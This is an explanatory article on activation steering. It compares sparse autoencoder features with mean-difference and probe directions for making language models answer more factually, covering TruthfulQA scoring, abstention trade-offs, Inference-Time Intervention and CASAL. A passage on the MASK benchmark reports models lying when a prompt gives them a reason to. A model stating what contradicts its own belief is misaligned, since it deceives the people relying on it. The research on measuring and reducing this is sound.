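# Sparse autoencoder features versus mean-difference directions for steering language models toward factual answers

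## What is being compared, and what counts as an improvement in factuality?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Some of what it writes is false, and developers can try to reduce the falsehoods by retraining the network or improving the prompt's instructions. In a third approach, activation steering, an operator adds a vector to the numbers passing through the network as it produces an answer, without changing the trained weights. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to run. An operator can also combine it with prompting.

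The result of steering depends heavily on which vector the operator adds. One family of methods computes the vector from labelled examples, such as true and false statements. Another takes it from a dictionary that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned without labels. Experiments can compare how much each improves the factuality of a model's answers, but researchers mean several different things by "factual", and answers that improve in one sense can get worse in another.

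### The residual stream and directions in it

The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds to it. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for layer ℓ as

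h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only route by which layers exchange information. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Later layers can therefore use a vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer in the same way as anything the model added itself.

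The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, is the usual explanation for why adding one vector would affect something as specific as truthfulness. Early support came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the several language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind becomes definite only once someone names the model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

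One case in the survey shows how much the definition matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Classifiers trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". The activations had encoded the pieces linearly all along, but by owner, which the researchers had not tested at first. The survey also lists work that reports linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models. By the same reasoning, that work does not guarantee that a truth direction exists in another model or for another definition of truth.

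"Linear" can also refer to more than one property. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, adding a direction changes the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. Steering with a vector from labelled examples requires the second property, and sparse autoencoders also rely on the third. The first is the easiest to demonstrate, but a direction that lets a classifier read a concept may not change the output when added.

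### Steering, and two places to get the vector

In its simplest form steering is the replacement

x → x + αv,

where x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, v is the direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Strengths are hard to compare across papers because they depend on the length of v and on the model. *Belief Dynamics* found roughly linear effects for strengths between −1 and 1, with diminishing returns beyond. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used strengths of 400 to 550 on one of Google's small Gemma 2 models, which amounts to adding a vector about twice as long as the activation it modifies. Nor does one strength suit every prompt. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier tests by Tan and colleagues in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed, weakened or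 even reversed its effect on others.

To get v from labelled examples, a researcher collects contrastive pairs, two sets of inputs that are meant to differ only in the property of interest. The mean-difference direction is the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. Papers also call it DiffMean, mass-mean or contrastive activation addition (CAA). The probe direction is similar, but it is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to distinguish the two sets. In both cases the researcher chooses the concept first, and the labels determine the vector.

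With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers instead learn the directions first and interpret them afterwards. An SAE is a network trained, without concept labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or SAE feature, contributes its own vector to the rebuilt activation, and researchers normally use this vector, called the decoder direction, as v. An automated pipeline writes a short description of each feature, and the researcher looks for one that seems to concern a concept such as truth or ignorance. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, that there is no ground-truth list of features against which to check such a dictionary.

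An SAE's dictionary is trained without labels, but choosing features from it often involves them. To find features for familiar and unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues first labelled names by whether the model could recall facts about them, then counted how often each feature was active on each group. An SAE method can therefore use the same labelled data as a mean-difference method, but it uses the data to pick a vector from a fixed set rather than to compute a new one.

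### Four things that "factual" can mean

The simplest target is whether a statement is true of the world, regardless of what the model could have known. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, gives the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games, but it was still consistent with the training data. *HalluLens* classifies it as a failure of factuality but not as a hallucination.

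Honesty is a different target because it concerns whether the model's statement matches its own belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that the receiver will take it as true. A model with a false belief is inaccurate but may still be honest. Because it is contentious to say that language models have beliefs, they use a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. They ask for this answer three times without pressure, then compare it with the answer the model gives under a prompt that provides a reason to lie. Among 27 models, those with more training compute held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures will have dated, but they show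 that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses this benchmark, so a gain there is a gain in honesty, and a model with many false beliefs could still score well.

The possible improvement also depends on whether the model knows the answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. When the model didn't know one of them, it could either decline to answer or make something up. A vector that targets this choice can change whether the model answers, but it cannot supply a birthplace the model never learned.

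The last target is whether the input supports the output, which matters when a model summarises a document or answers questions about one. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the example of a source text that gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. A model that replies 1998 is factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, and reserve "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data.

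Papers use "hallucination" for failures on several of these targets. Ferrando and colleagues define it as fluent text that is factually incorrect or unsupported by available information, which includes the Tokyo answer that Bang and colleagues exclude. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that nobody has generally shown that a model's training data contains the answers to all the questions in ordinary trivia sets, so a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use knowledge the model has.

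### TruthfulQA and its two scores

Much of the work on steering for truth relies on one test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, and some people would answer them wrongly because of a common false belief. The test is designed to catch "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model makes because its training text contains them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models of that period were generally less truthful on the test, but Ren and colleagues note that later models have reversed this trend.

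Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect score. They therefore score informativeness separately and also report the share of answers that are both true and informative. The best GPT-3 setting was truthful on 58% of questions but both true and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant. Well over half of the model's truthful answers were therefore uninformative. Different prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably but had little effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative. A steering vector could easily raise truthfulness without raising that share, and a paper that reported only the truthfulness score would present the result as a success.

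TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. The score is the probability the model assigns to the true reference answers, divided by the total it assigns to the true and false ones. A model that scores better on this version may or may not write more truthful answers.

Bang and colleagues consider the test saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they found incorrect reference answers in it. Lin and colleagues had earlier measured 6 to 7% disagreement with outside checkers, and attributed some of it to the checkers' mistakes. The more serious limit for steering is that the questions cover popular misconceptions, so success on them is weak evidence that a model will get an obscure date right or avoid making up a citation.

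### Why "fewer hallucinations" is ambiguous

The problem with silence goes beyond TruthfulQA. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| System B | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% |

System B makes half as many errors as System A, so a paper could truthfully report that it cuts hallucinations by 50%. But B also gives 25 fewer correct answers, and the answers it does give are hardly more reliable than A's. Deleting 40 of A's 90 answers at random would leave, on average, about 33 correct and 17 wrong, which is nearly B's result. B therefore makes fewer errors mostly because it answers fewer questions, and it is only slightly better than chance at withholding wrong answers rather than correct ones.

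Whether B is still preferable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points, then A scores 60 − 30k and B scores 35 − 15k. B scores higher when k exceeds 5/3, a penalty that may well be appropriate for questions about drug doses but too harsh for a pub quiz. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions set such a standard by stating how confident a model should be before it answers. A penalty of k = 5/3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 62.5%.

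A model can also abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of factual questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A web post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the results for two of the company's older models. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The second model made 49 fewer errors per hundred questions and gave two fewer correct answers. Abstaining at the same rate but at random would have lost about twelve correct answers. The two models were trained separately, so this is not a comparison of one model with and without a steering vector, but it shows the kind of trade-off a good vector would have to produce.

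Some studies use metrics that favor abstaining over answering. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 items derived from TruthfulQA in which the model receives no supporting text and should always abstain. Any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. This is a fair test of whether a model stays within the evidence it is given, but the results are not comparable to ordinary TruthfulQA scores.

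### What a comparison has to measure

A fair comparison of steering vectors starts with how many of the unsteered model's correct answers stay correct under steering. Total accuracy can hide this, since a vector that corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong leaves the total unchanged.

The wrong answers also need to be examined question by question. Steering can turn an error into a correct answer, an abstention or a different error, and only a correct answer gives the reader a fact. Some apparent errors are valid answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match grader will reject a valid answer if its list of accepted phrasings omits it.

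Steering can also damage the model's other output. The added vector affects everything the model writes while steering is on, including text unrelated to the facts in question. Wu and colleagues note that SAEs and several other steering methods trade control over the output against the model's existing capabilities. Two methods are comparable only if their steering strengths were chosen by the same rule, and if fluency and unrelated skills were checked at those strengths.

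Finally, the two methods can be compared on whether the researcher can tell what the vector changed. If the false statements in a labelled set happen to be longer than the true ones, the mean-difference direction will partly encode length, and the calculation won't reveal this. An SAE feature comes with a written description, which is an advantage if the description is right. But a feature described as "uncertainty" may actually respond to apologetic phrasing, in which case steering with it would produce more apologies without reducing errors.

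## How are the two kinds of direction built, and how are they related?

A researcher with labelled examples can compute a mean-difference direction in minutes, while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes far more data and computing. The two are related because the mean difference can be written as a sum of SAE decoder directions plus a remainder. One can use that sum to work out how each method is likely to miss a direction for truth.

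### The mean-difference direction

The researcher runs the model on two sets of inputs, such as true and false statements, and stores the residual stream at one layer and chosen token positions. Writing x⁺ for the activations on the true side and x⁻ for those on the false side, the direction is

v = mean(x⁺) − mean(x⁻).

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of inputs that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. They subtracted the activations within each pair and then averaged the differences. This gives the same result as subtracting the two averages, so the benefit of pairing comes from the matched data, where anything that contributes equally to both inputs in a pair cancels.

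One input in each pair ends in "A" and the other in "B", so the letters do not cancel within a pair. If the desired answer were always A, the direction would partly represent the letter. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) used the same kind of pairs and assigned the letters at random.

The choice of token to read from also matters. To choose one, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a run about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations at the end of the statement and at the full stop after it were among those that affected the answer. They used the activations at the full stop because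 those at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" close together whether true or false. Wu and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens of their examples.

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer and kept the layers where it had the largest effect on held-out questions. These were layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

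The last choice is how strongly to steer. The raw vector v already has a natural scale, because adding it once moves the average false activation onto the average true one. Many researchers instead divide v by its length and set the strength separately. Wu and colleagues multiplied the largest activation they had observed for the concept by one of 14 factors, chose the best factor on half of the test instructions, and reported results on the other half. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used a multiple of the average activation length for the negative examples, which makes the relative size of the push comparable across layers and models.

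### The probe direction

A linear probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)),

and training adjusts w to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The resulting w is the probe direction. It may separate true from false statements very well and still point away from the direction along which the model represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark explain why with a second feature that overlaps with truth. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, lies along (0.6, 0.8). The topic varies a lot, but equally among true and false statements, so its average is the same in both groups and the mean difference points along (1, 0). A probe classifies better if it ignores the topic, which requires a direction perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), such as (0.8, −0.6). That direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with truth. It equals 1.25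 times the truth direction minus 0.75 times the topic direction, so adding it to the residual stream also changes the topic, which makes it a less precise steering vector than the mean difference.

The two directions have an exact relationship under some assumptions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, with each measured from the average of its own side. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance on both sides, logistic regression finds the direction

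w ∝ Σ⁻¹v.

A probe direction is a mean difference corrected for how other features vary. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the correction leaves the mean-difference direction unchanged.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

An SAE processes an activation in two steps. The encoder computes a number for each feature j,

a_j(x) = JumpReLU(w_j·x + c_j),

where w_j and c_j are learned weights and a learned bias. JumpReLU sets the number to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Older SAEs use ReLU, which has its threshold fixed at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of its dictionary vectors plus a constant:

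x̂ = Σ_j a_j(x) d_j + b.

During training, an optimiser adjusts all these weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features).

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead penalised the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder vector. Without that multiplier, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking an activation and lengthening its decoder vector to match.

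Neither term in the autoencoder's training loss refers to truth or any other concept. A concept that makes little difference to the activations may get no feature of its own, because leaving it out barely raises the loss. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A larger dictionary doesn't provide proportionally more usable features, since about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

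Each SAE feature has an encoder vector w_j, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector d_j, which is what the feature contributes to the activation. Researchers steer with the decoder vector. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An encoder vector has to detect its feature among many overlapping ones, so its direction can differ from the feature's for the same reason that a truth probe's does.

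### Adding a feature and clamping it

With the decoder direction d_k for a feature k, an operator can steer exactly as with a mean difference, by replacing x with x + αd_k. The alternative is clamping, which sets the activation of the feature to α whatever it was before. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen adopt from Templeton and colleagues, the operator computes the reconstruction error x − x̂, replaces a_k(x) with α, decodes, and adds the error back. Only one term of the sum has changed, so the result simplifies to

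x → x + (α − a_k(x)) d_k.

If α = 10, adding and clamping both shift the residual stream by 10d_k where the feature is inactive. Where the feature's activation is already 8, adding still shifts the residual stream by 10d_k, but clamping shifts it by only 2d_k. Where the feature's activation is 15, clamping shifts the residual stream by −5d_k. Clamping to zero removes the feature's contribution, which no fixed addition can do for every token.

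The formula holds only if the operator adds back the reconstruction error. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats this step as optional. Skipping it replaces x with x̂, which deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The model's answers may then change even if the feature is clamped to its original activation. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids the problem by using decoder vectors as ordinary steering vectors, without passing the activation through the SAE.

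Clamping does not require a dictionary either. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives a version for any steering vector v, with u = v/‖v‖:

x → x + αv − (u·x)u.

This removes x's existing component along v and then adds a fixed amount. The dot product u·x measures that component, whereas an SAE would use its encoder and threshold, so the two forms of clamping can shift the same activation by different amounts. Comparing a clamped SAE feature with an added mean difference therefore changes both the direction and the type of intervention.

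### The mean difference as a sum of SAE features

Let ε(x) stand for the reconstruction error. By definition, every activation satisfies

x = Σ_j a_j(x) d_j + b + ε(x).

Average this equation over the true examples, average it over the false ones, and subtract. The constant b cancels, which leaves

v = Σ_j Δa_j d_j + Δε.

Here Δa_j is feature j's average activation on the true side minus its average on the false side, and Δε is the same difference for the reconstruction error. A mean-difference direction is therefore a weighted sum of decoder directions plus the part the SAE doesn't reconstruct. If only one feature's average activation differs between the two sides and Δε is zero, v and that feature's decoder direction are the same steering vector up to scale.

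The equation holds for any SAE, even a badly trained one, because ε(x) is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it isn't evidence that the features correspond to real concepts. The share of variance explained doesn't determine the size of Δε either. Large errors cancel if they are the same on average for true and false statements. But if truth accounts for under 1% of the variance, an SAE that explains 99% of it could still leave the whole difference between true and false in Δε. No feature from that SAE would then steer towards truth, although the mean difference would.

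The weights Δa_j can be negative even though feature activations cannot. Mayne and colleagues examined a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active on either side, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. Steering with a mean difference therefore lowers many features and raises others. To get the weights, a researcher has to encode the model's individual activations first and then subtract. Running the encoder directly on v gives misleading numbers, which has hampered attempts to interpret steering vectors with an SAE.

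### When the true examples are also more formal

Suppose that an SAE has features for truth, formality and some third property, with decoder directions that are perpendicular and have length 1, and that Δε is zero. The cosine between v and the direction of feature k is then

Δa_k / √(Σ_j Δa_j²).

Suppose a researcher takes true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones from a web forum. Average activation differs between the sets by 2 for truth, 3 for formality and 0 for the third feature. The mean difference is (2, 3, 0), with length √13, or about 3.6. Its cosine is 2/√13 ≈ 0.55 with truth and 0.83 with formality. Steering at strength 10 raises truth by 5.5 and formality by 8.3, and a higher strength increases both in the same proportion. The model's answers may therefore sound more like an encyclopedia without being much more accurate.

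Matched pairs remove the problem. If each true statement has a false counterpart in the same style, the formality difference is zero, v becomes (2, 0, 0), and the cosine with truth is 1. Not every study has such pairs. For their benchmark, Wu and colleagues generated the positive examples with GPT-4o-mini and the negative ones with the Gemma model they planned to steer, using separately sampled instructions. A mean difference on these data may partly reflect differences between the two models' writing styles.

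To test how mixed a mean-difference direction can be, Hiramatsu and colleagues built one by subtracting average activations on general instructions from those on biomedical questions. They used it to steer two models on 128 everyday instructions, and had another language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer. The concepts varied widely, and for one model they included immune signalling, mouse models and fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The average cosine similarity between the concepts' text embeddings was 0.14 to 0.21, depending on the model and layer. The researchers then split the vector into components with a small SAE trained on activation differences. For the components they selected, the average similarity was 0.33 to 0.46, though their control indicates that part of that gain came from the selection. Biomedical text differs from general text in many ways, so a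 direction built from the narrower contrast between true and false statements may well be less mixed.

Even matched pairs cannot separate truth from a property that changes whenever truth does. Panickssery and colleagues argue that varying only the answer cancels other confounding variables, but it would not cancel the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark describe. Beijing and China often appear together in text, so changing "The city of Beijing is in China" to "The city of Beijing is in Poland" makes the statement false and also breaks the association. A direction built from such pairs might represent either truth or association.

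Negated statements help separate truth from association, because "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false but keeps the association between Beijing and China. If truth and association each differ by 2, the mean difference is (2, 2) for plain statements and (2, −2) for negated ones, and the average of the two is (2, 0). The two mean-difference vectors would also be perpendicular. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false city statements was nearly perpendicular to the corresponding axis for their negated versions.

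### When truth is split over several features

An SAE can fail in a different way even when the data are perfectly matched. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that one property of a model may be split across several dictionary entries or absorbed into a more specific one. Suppose the dictionary has separate features for true statements about geography, arithmetic and vocabulary, and the average activation of each differs by 2 between the true and false examples. The mean difference is then (2, 2, 2), which has length √12, so each feature has a cosine of 2/√12 ≈ 0.58 with it.

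At strength 10, steering with the mean difference raises each of the three features by 5.8. Steering with the geography feature's decoder direction raises that feature by 10 and leaves the other two unchanged, so answers about capital cities might improve while arithmetic does not. The single decoder direction may even be preferable if the operator cares only about geography. When the mean difference is split evenly over n features, its cosine with each decoder direction is 1/√n, which falls to 0.32 for ten features. These cosines describe only the vectors, and the effect on answers depends on how later layers use each feature.

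Real decoder directions are not perpendicular, which complicates both examples. Mayne and colleagues report two features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so raising one has much the same effect as lowering the other.

### Which labels each method needs

A mean difference or a probe requires a label for every example. With an SAE, the researcher needs labels only to choose a feature, and can use a written description instead. Wu and colleagues tried both methods. In the labelled version, they chose the feature with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that a feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

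Using labels to select a feature reintroduces the confounds. In the formality example, the difference is 3 for formality and 2 for truth, so a researcher who picks the feature with the largest difference picks formality. That feature's direction has a cosine of zero with truth, compared with 0.55 for the mean difference from the same data. A different score could reverse the choice. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a score by Zhao and colleagues that divides the difference by the sum of the feature's variances on the two sides. If formality has a variance of 4 on each side and truth a variance of 1, formality scores 3/8 and truth scores 1.

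Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. They ranked each feature by its worst result across players, films, cities and songs, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low. They also discarded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

Confounded data can mislead either method. They add the confound to the mean difference, and they can lead a researcher to choose the wrong SAE feature entirely. A single feature may also capture only part of the model's representation of truth, a risk the mean difference doesn't share. A researcher can reduce this risk by keeping several features, weighted by their differences Δa_j, but adding more features brings the vector closer to the mean difference, including its confounds.

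## How far have mean-difference and probe directions reduced false answers?

Training a sparse autoencoder to improve factuality is only worthwhile if its features do better than directions computed directly from labelled examples. Those simpler directions have made models repeat fewer misconceptions, decline more questions they cannot answer and lie less under pressure. Some of the gain comes from models answering fewer questions. In several comparisons, a good prompt or ordinary fine-tuning did about as well or better.

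### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to reduce false answers, mainly in LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, linear probes on the model's activations identified true answers far more reliably than the model wrote them. The gap of about 40 percentage points suggested that the model had information it wasn't using.

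Li and colleagues steered attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, which run in parallel and each add a vector to the residual stream. The researchers turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, recorded every head's output at the last token of each pair, and trained one probe per head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was right on 83.3% of held-out pairs. The researchers settled on the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every token the model generated, they added to each chosen head's output the vector

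α σ θ,

where θ is that head's truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α is the steering strength. Choosing heads mattered, since steering all of them gave a clearly smaller improvement.

For θ they compared the probe's weights with the mean difference, and tuned α separately for each:

| Direction | Truthful answers | Truthful × informative | Change in predictions |
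|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.6% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 32.3% | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 36.3% | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 45.1% | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text. Steering with the mean difference improved the combined score by 11.8 points, while steering with the probe weights improved it by 4.3. The mean difference also changed the web-text predictions more than four times as much, so its larger gain is partly due to stronger steering.

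The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, which penalises abstention too lightly. In a separate run that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, steering raised truthfulness from 31.6% to 49.1% and the combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Dividing the combined score by truthfulness gives the share of informative answers, which fell from about 97% to 89%. If all the uninformative answers were truthful, as "I have no comment" is, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative would have risen from 28.1% to 37.7%, a gain of about 10 points instead of 13.

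Few-shot prompting, which puts a few example questions and answers in the prompt, did better than steering alone. Using the same share of TruthfulQA, it scored 49.5% for truthfulness and 49.5% for the product of truthfulness and informativeness, so uninformative answers did not lower its score. Adding steering to the prompt raised the product slightly, to 51.4%. Supervised fine-tuning reached a product of 36.1%.

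An appendix to the paper lists answers before and after steering. Of 22 questions about superstitions, 8 answers changed from false to true, none changed from true to false, and 5 stayed false. When asked about smashing a mirror, the steered model no longer predicted seven years of bad luck and said instead that the pieces would break. Of 17 questions about weather, 5 answers became true, 1 became false, and 10 stayed false. When asked where it never stops raining, the model answered the rain forest before steering and the desert after. One answer listed as newly true, that winters in London and New York are similar, contradicts the test's reference answer. These are only two of 38 categories, but the results are consistent with a vector that makes the model less likely to repeat folklore but doesn't add knowledge of geography.

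Li and colleagues also tried the TruthfulQA directions on three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam-style test. The directions therefore carried over to other factual questions. However, the model could not abstain in these tests, and it only had to rank the correct answer above the wrong ones offered, so the results are weak evidence about answers it writes itself.

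### What *The Geometry of Truth* added

A direction taken from TruthfulQA might reflect how that test words its answers. Marks and Tegmark used plainer sentences built from templates (a city is in a country, a Spanish word means an English one, one number is larger than another), and made further sets by negating these sentences or joining two with "and" or "or". As a control, they collected non-factual text that ended in either a model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely one. A direction from the control set should capture how plausible text is, but not whether it is true.

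They then gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. When the third statement was false, they added a direction taken from different data, such as the city statements, to the model's activations at the end of that statement. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones.

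In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 and the probe direction scored 0.13. With negated statements in the data, the scores were 0.85 and 0.33. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.58 against 0.55 for the plain city statements and 0.81 against 0.61 with negations. The mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered both models, the four true/false training sets, and pushes from false to true and from true to false. The two kinds of direction classified the Spanish statements with about equal accuracy.

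This is good evidence that the mean difference can control a model's verdict on a statement, but not that it reduces false answers, because half of the interventions worked by making the model accept a false statement, and the model had no option to abstain.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text, which served as a control, scored 0.70. This was almost as high as the score for the mean difference from city statements, although the control direction was poor at classifying truth. Truth and plausibility had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so steering towards plausible text could have looked like steering towards true text. A vector that steers towards plausibility would be little use against hallucinations, which are usually plausible.

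*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers one explanation of why a truth direction would exist. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on text where true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn the distinction in the same way, adding the direction may work by making the model continue as if it were in the middle of a reliable document.

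### Why an accurate probe can be a weak steering vector

In the earlier example of truth and topic, the probe classified better by cancelling the topic, so adding its weights also changed the topic. Li and colleagues point out that adding the probe's weights is the same as taking one gradient step to raise the probe's score. No other change of the same size to the activation raises that score as much. But the model's later layers don't use the probe, and they may depend on quite different aspects of the activation.

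The way researchers scale the vectors can make the probe direction look weaker still. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by its own probe's score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For probe weights w and mean difference v, that gives the vector

(w·v / ‖w‖²) w.

In the truth-and-topic example, the probe vector is (0.64, −0.48), which moves the activation 64% as far along v as the mean difference does. In general, this fraction is the square of the cosine between w and v, so at a cosine of 0.3 the probe vector moves the activation 9% as far. Some of the large gap in the 13-billion-parameter model could therefore come from this smaller movement along v. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the strength for each direction, and the mean difference still performed better.

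Probe and mean-difference directions don't always diverge. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found that their probe weights closely matched the mean difference at every layer. This may be because their training penalised large weights. A strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, and when the two classes have equally many examples, logistic regression first moves the weights away from zero exactly along the mean difference.

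### Training the effect into the weights

Using a fixed vector to make a model abstain pushes every question towards "unknown", including those the model could have answered. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, instead uses the mean difference to produce training targets. The property it targets is whether the model knows the answer.

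The method first samples ten answers to each question. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong. The mean difference v is the average activation at the last token of unknown questions minus the average for known questions. The method then retrains part of a single layer to move activations for unknown questions along v and those for known questions the opposite way. At strength 1, perfect training would triple the distance between the two averages. The retrained layer responds differently to different questions, and no steering vector has to be added while the model runs.

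Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts and gets wrong. Abstaining on an unknown question therefore counts as a success, and they report refusals on known questions separately. Results on questions outside the training groups were as follows:

| Test | Hallucination rate, unknown | Refusals, known | Accuracy, known |
|---|---|---|---|
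| TriviaQA, before | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA, after | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |
| PopQA, before | 74.4% | 18.2% | 91.1% |
| PopQA, after | 23.4% | 19.1% | 84.3% |

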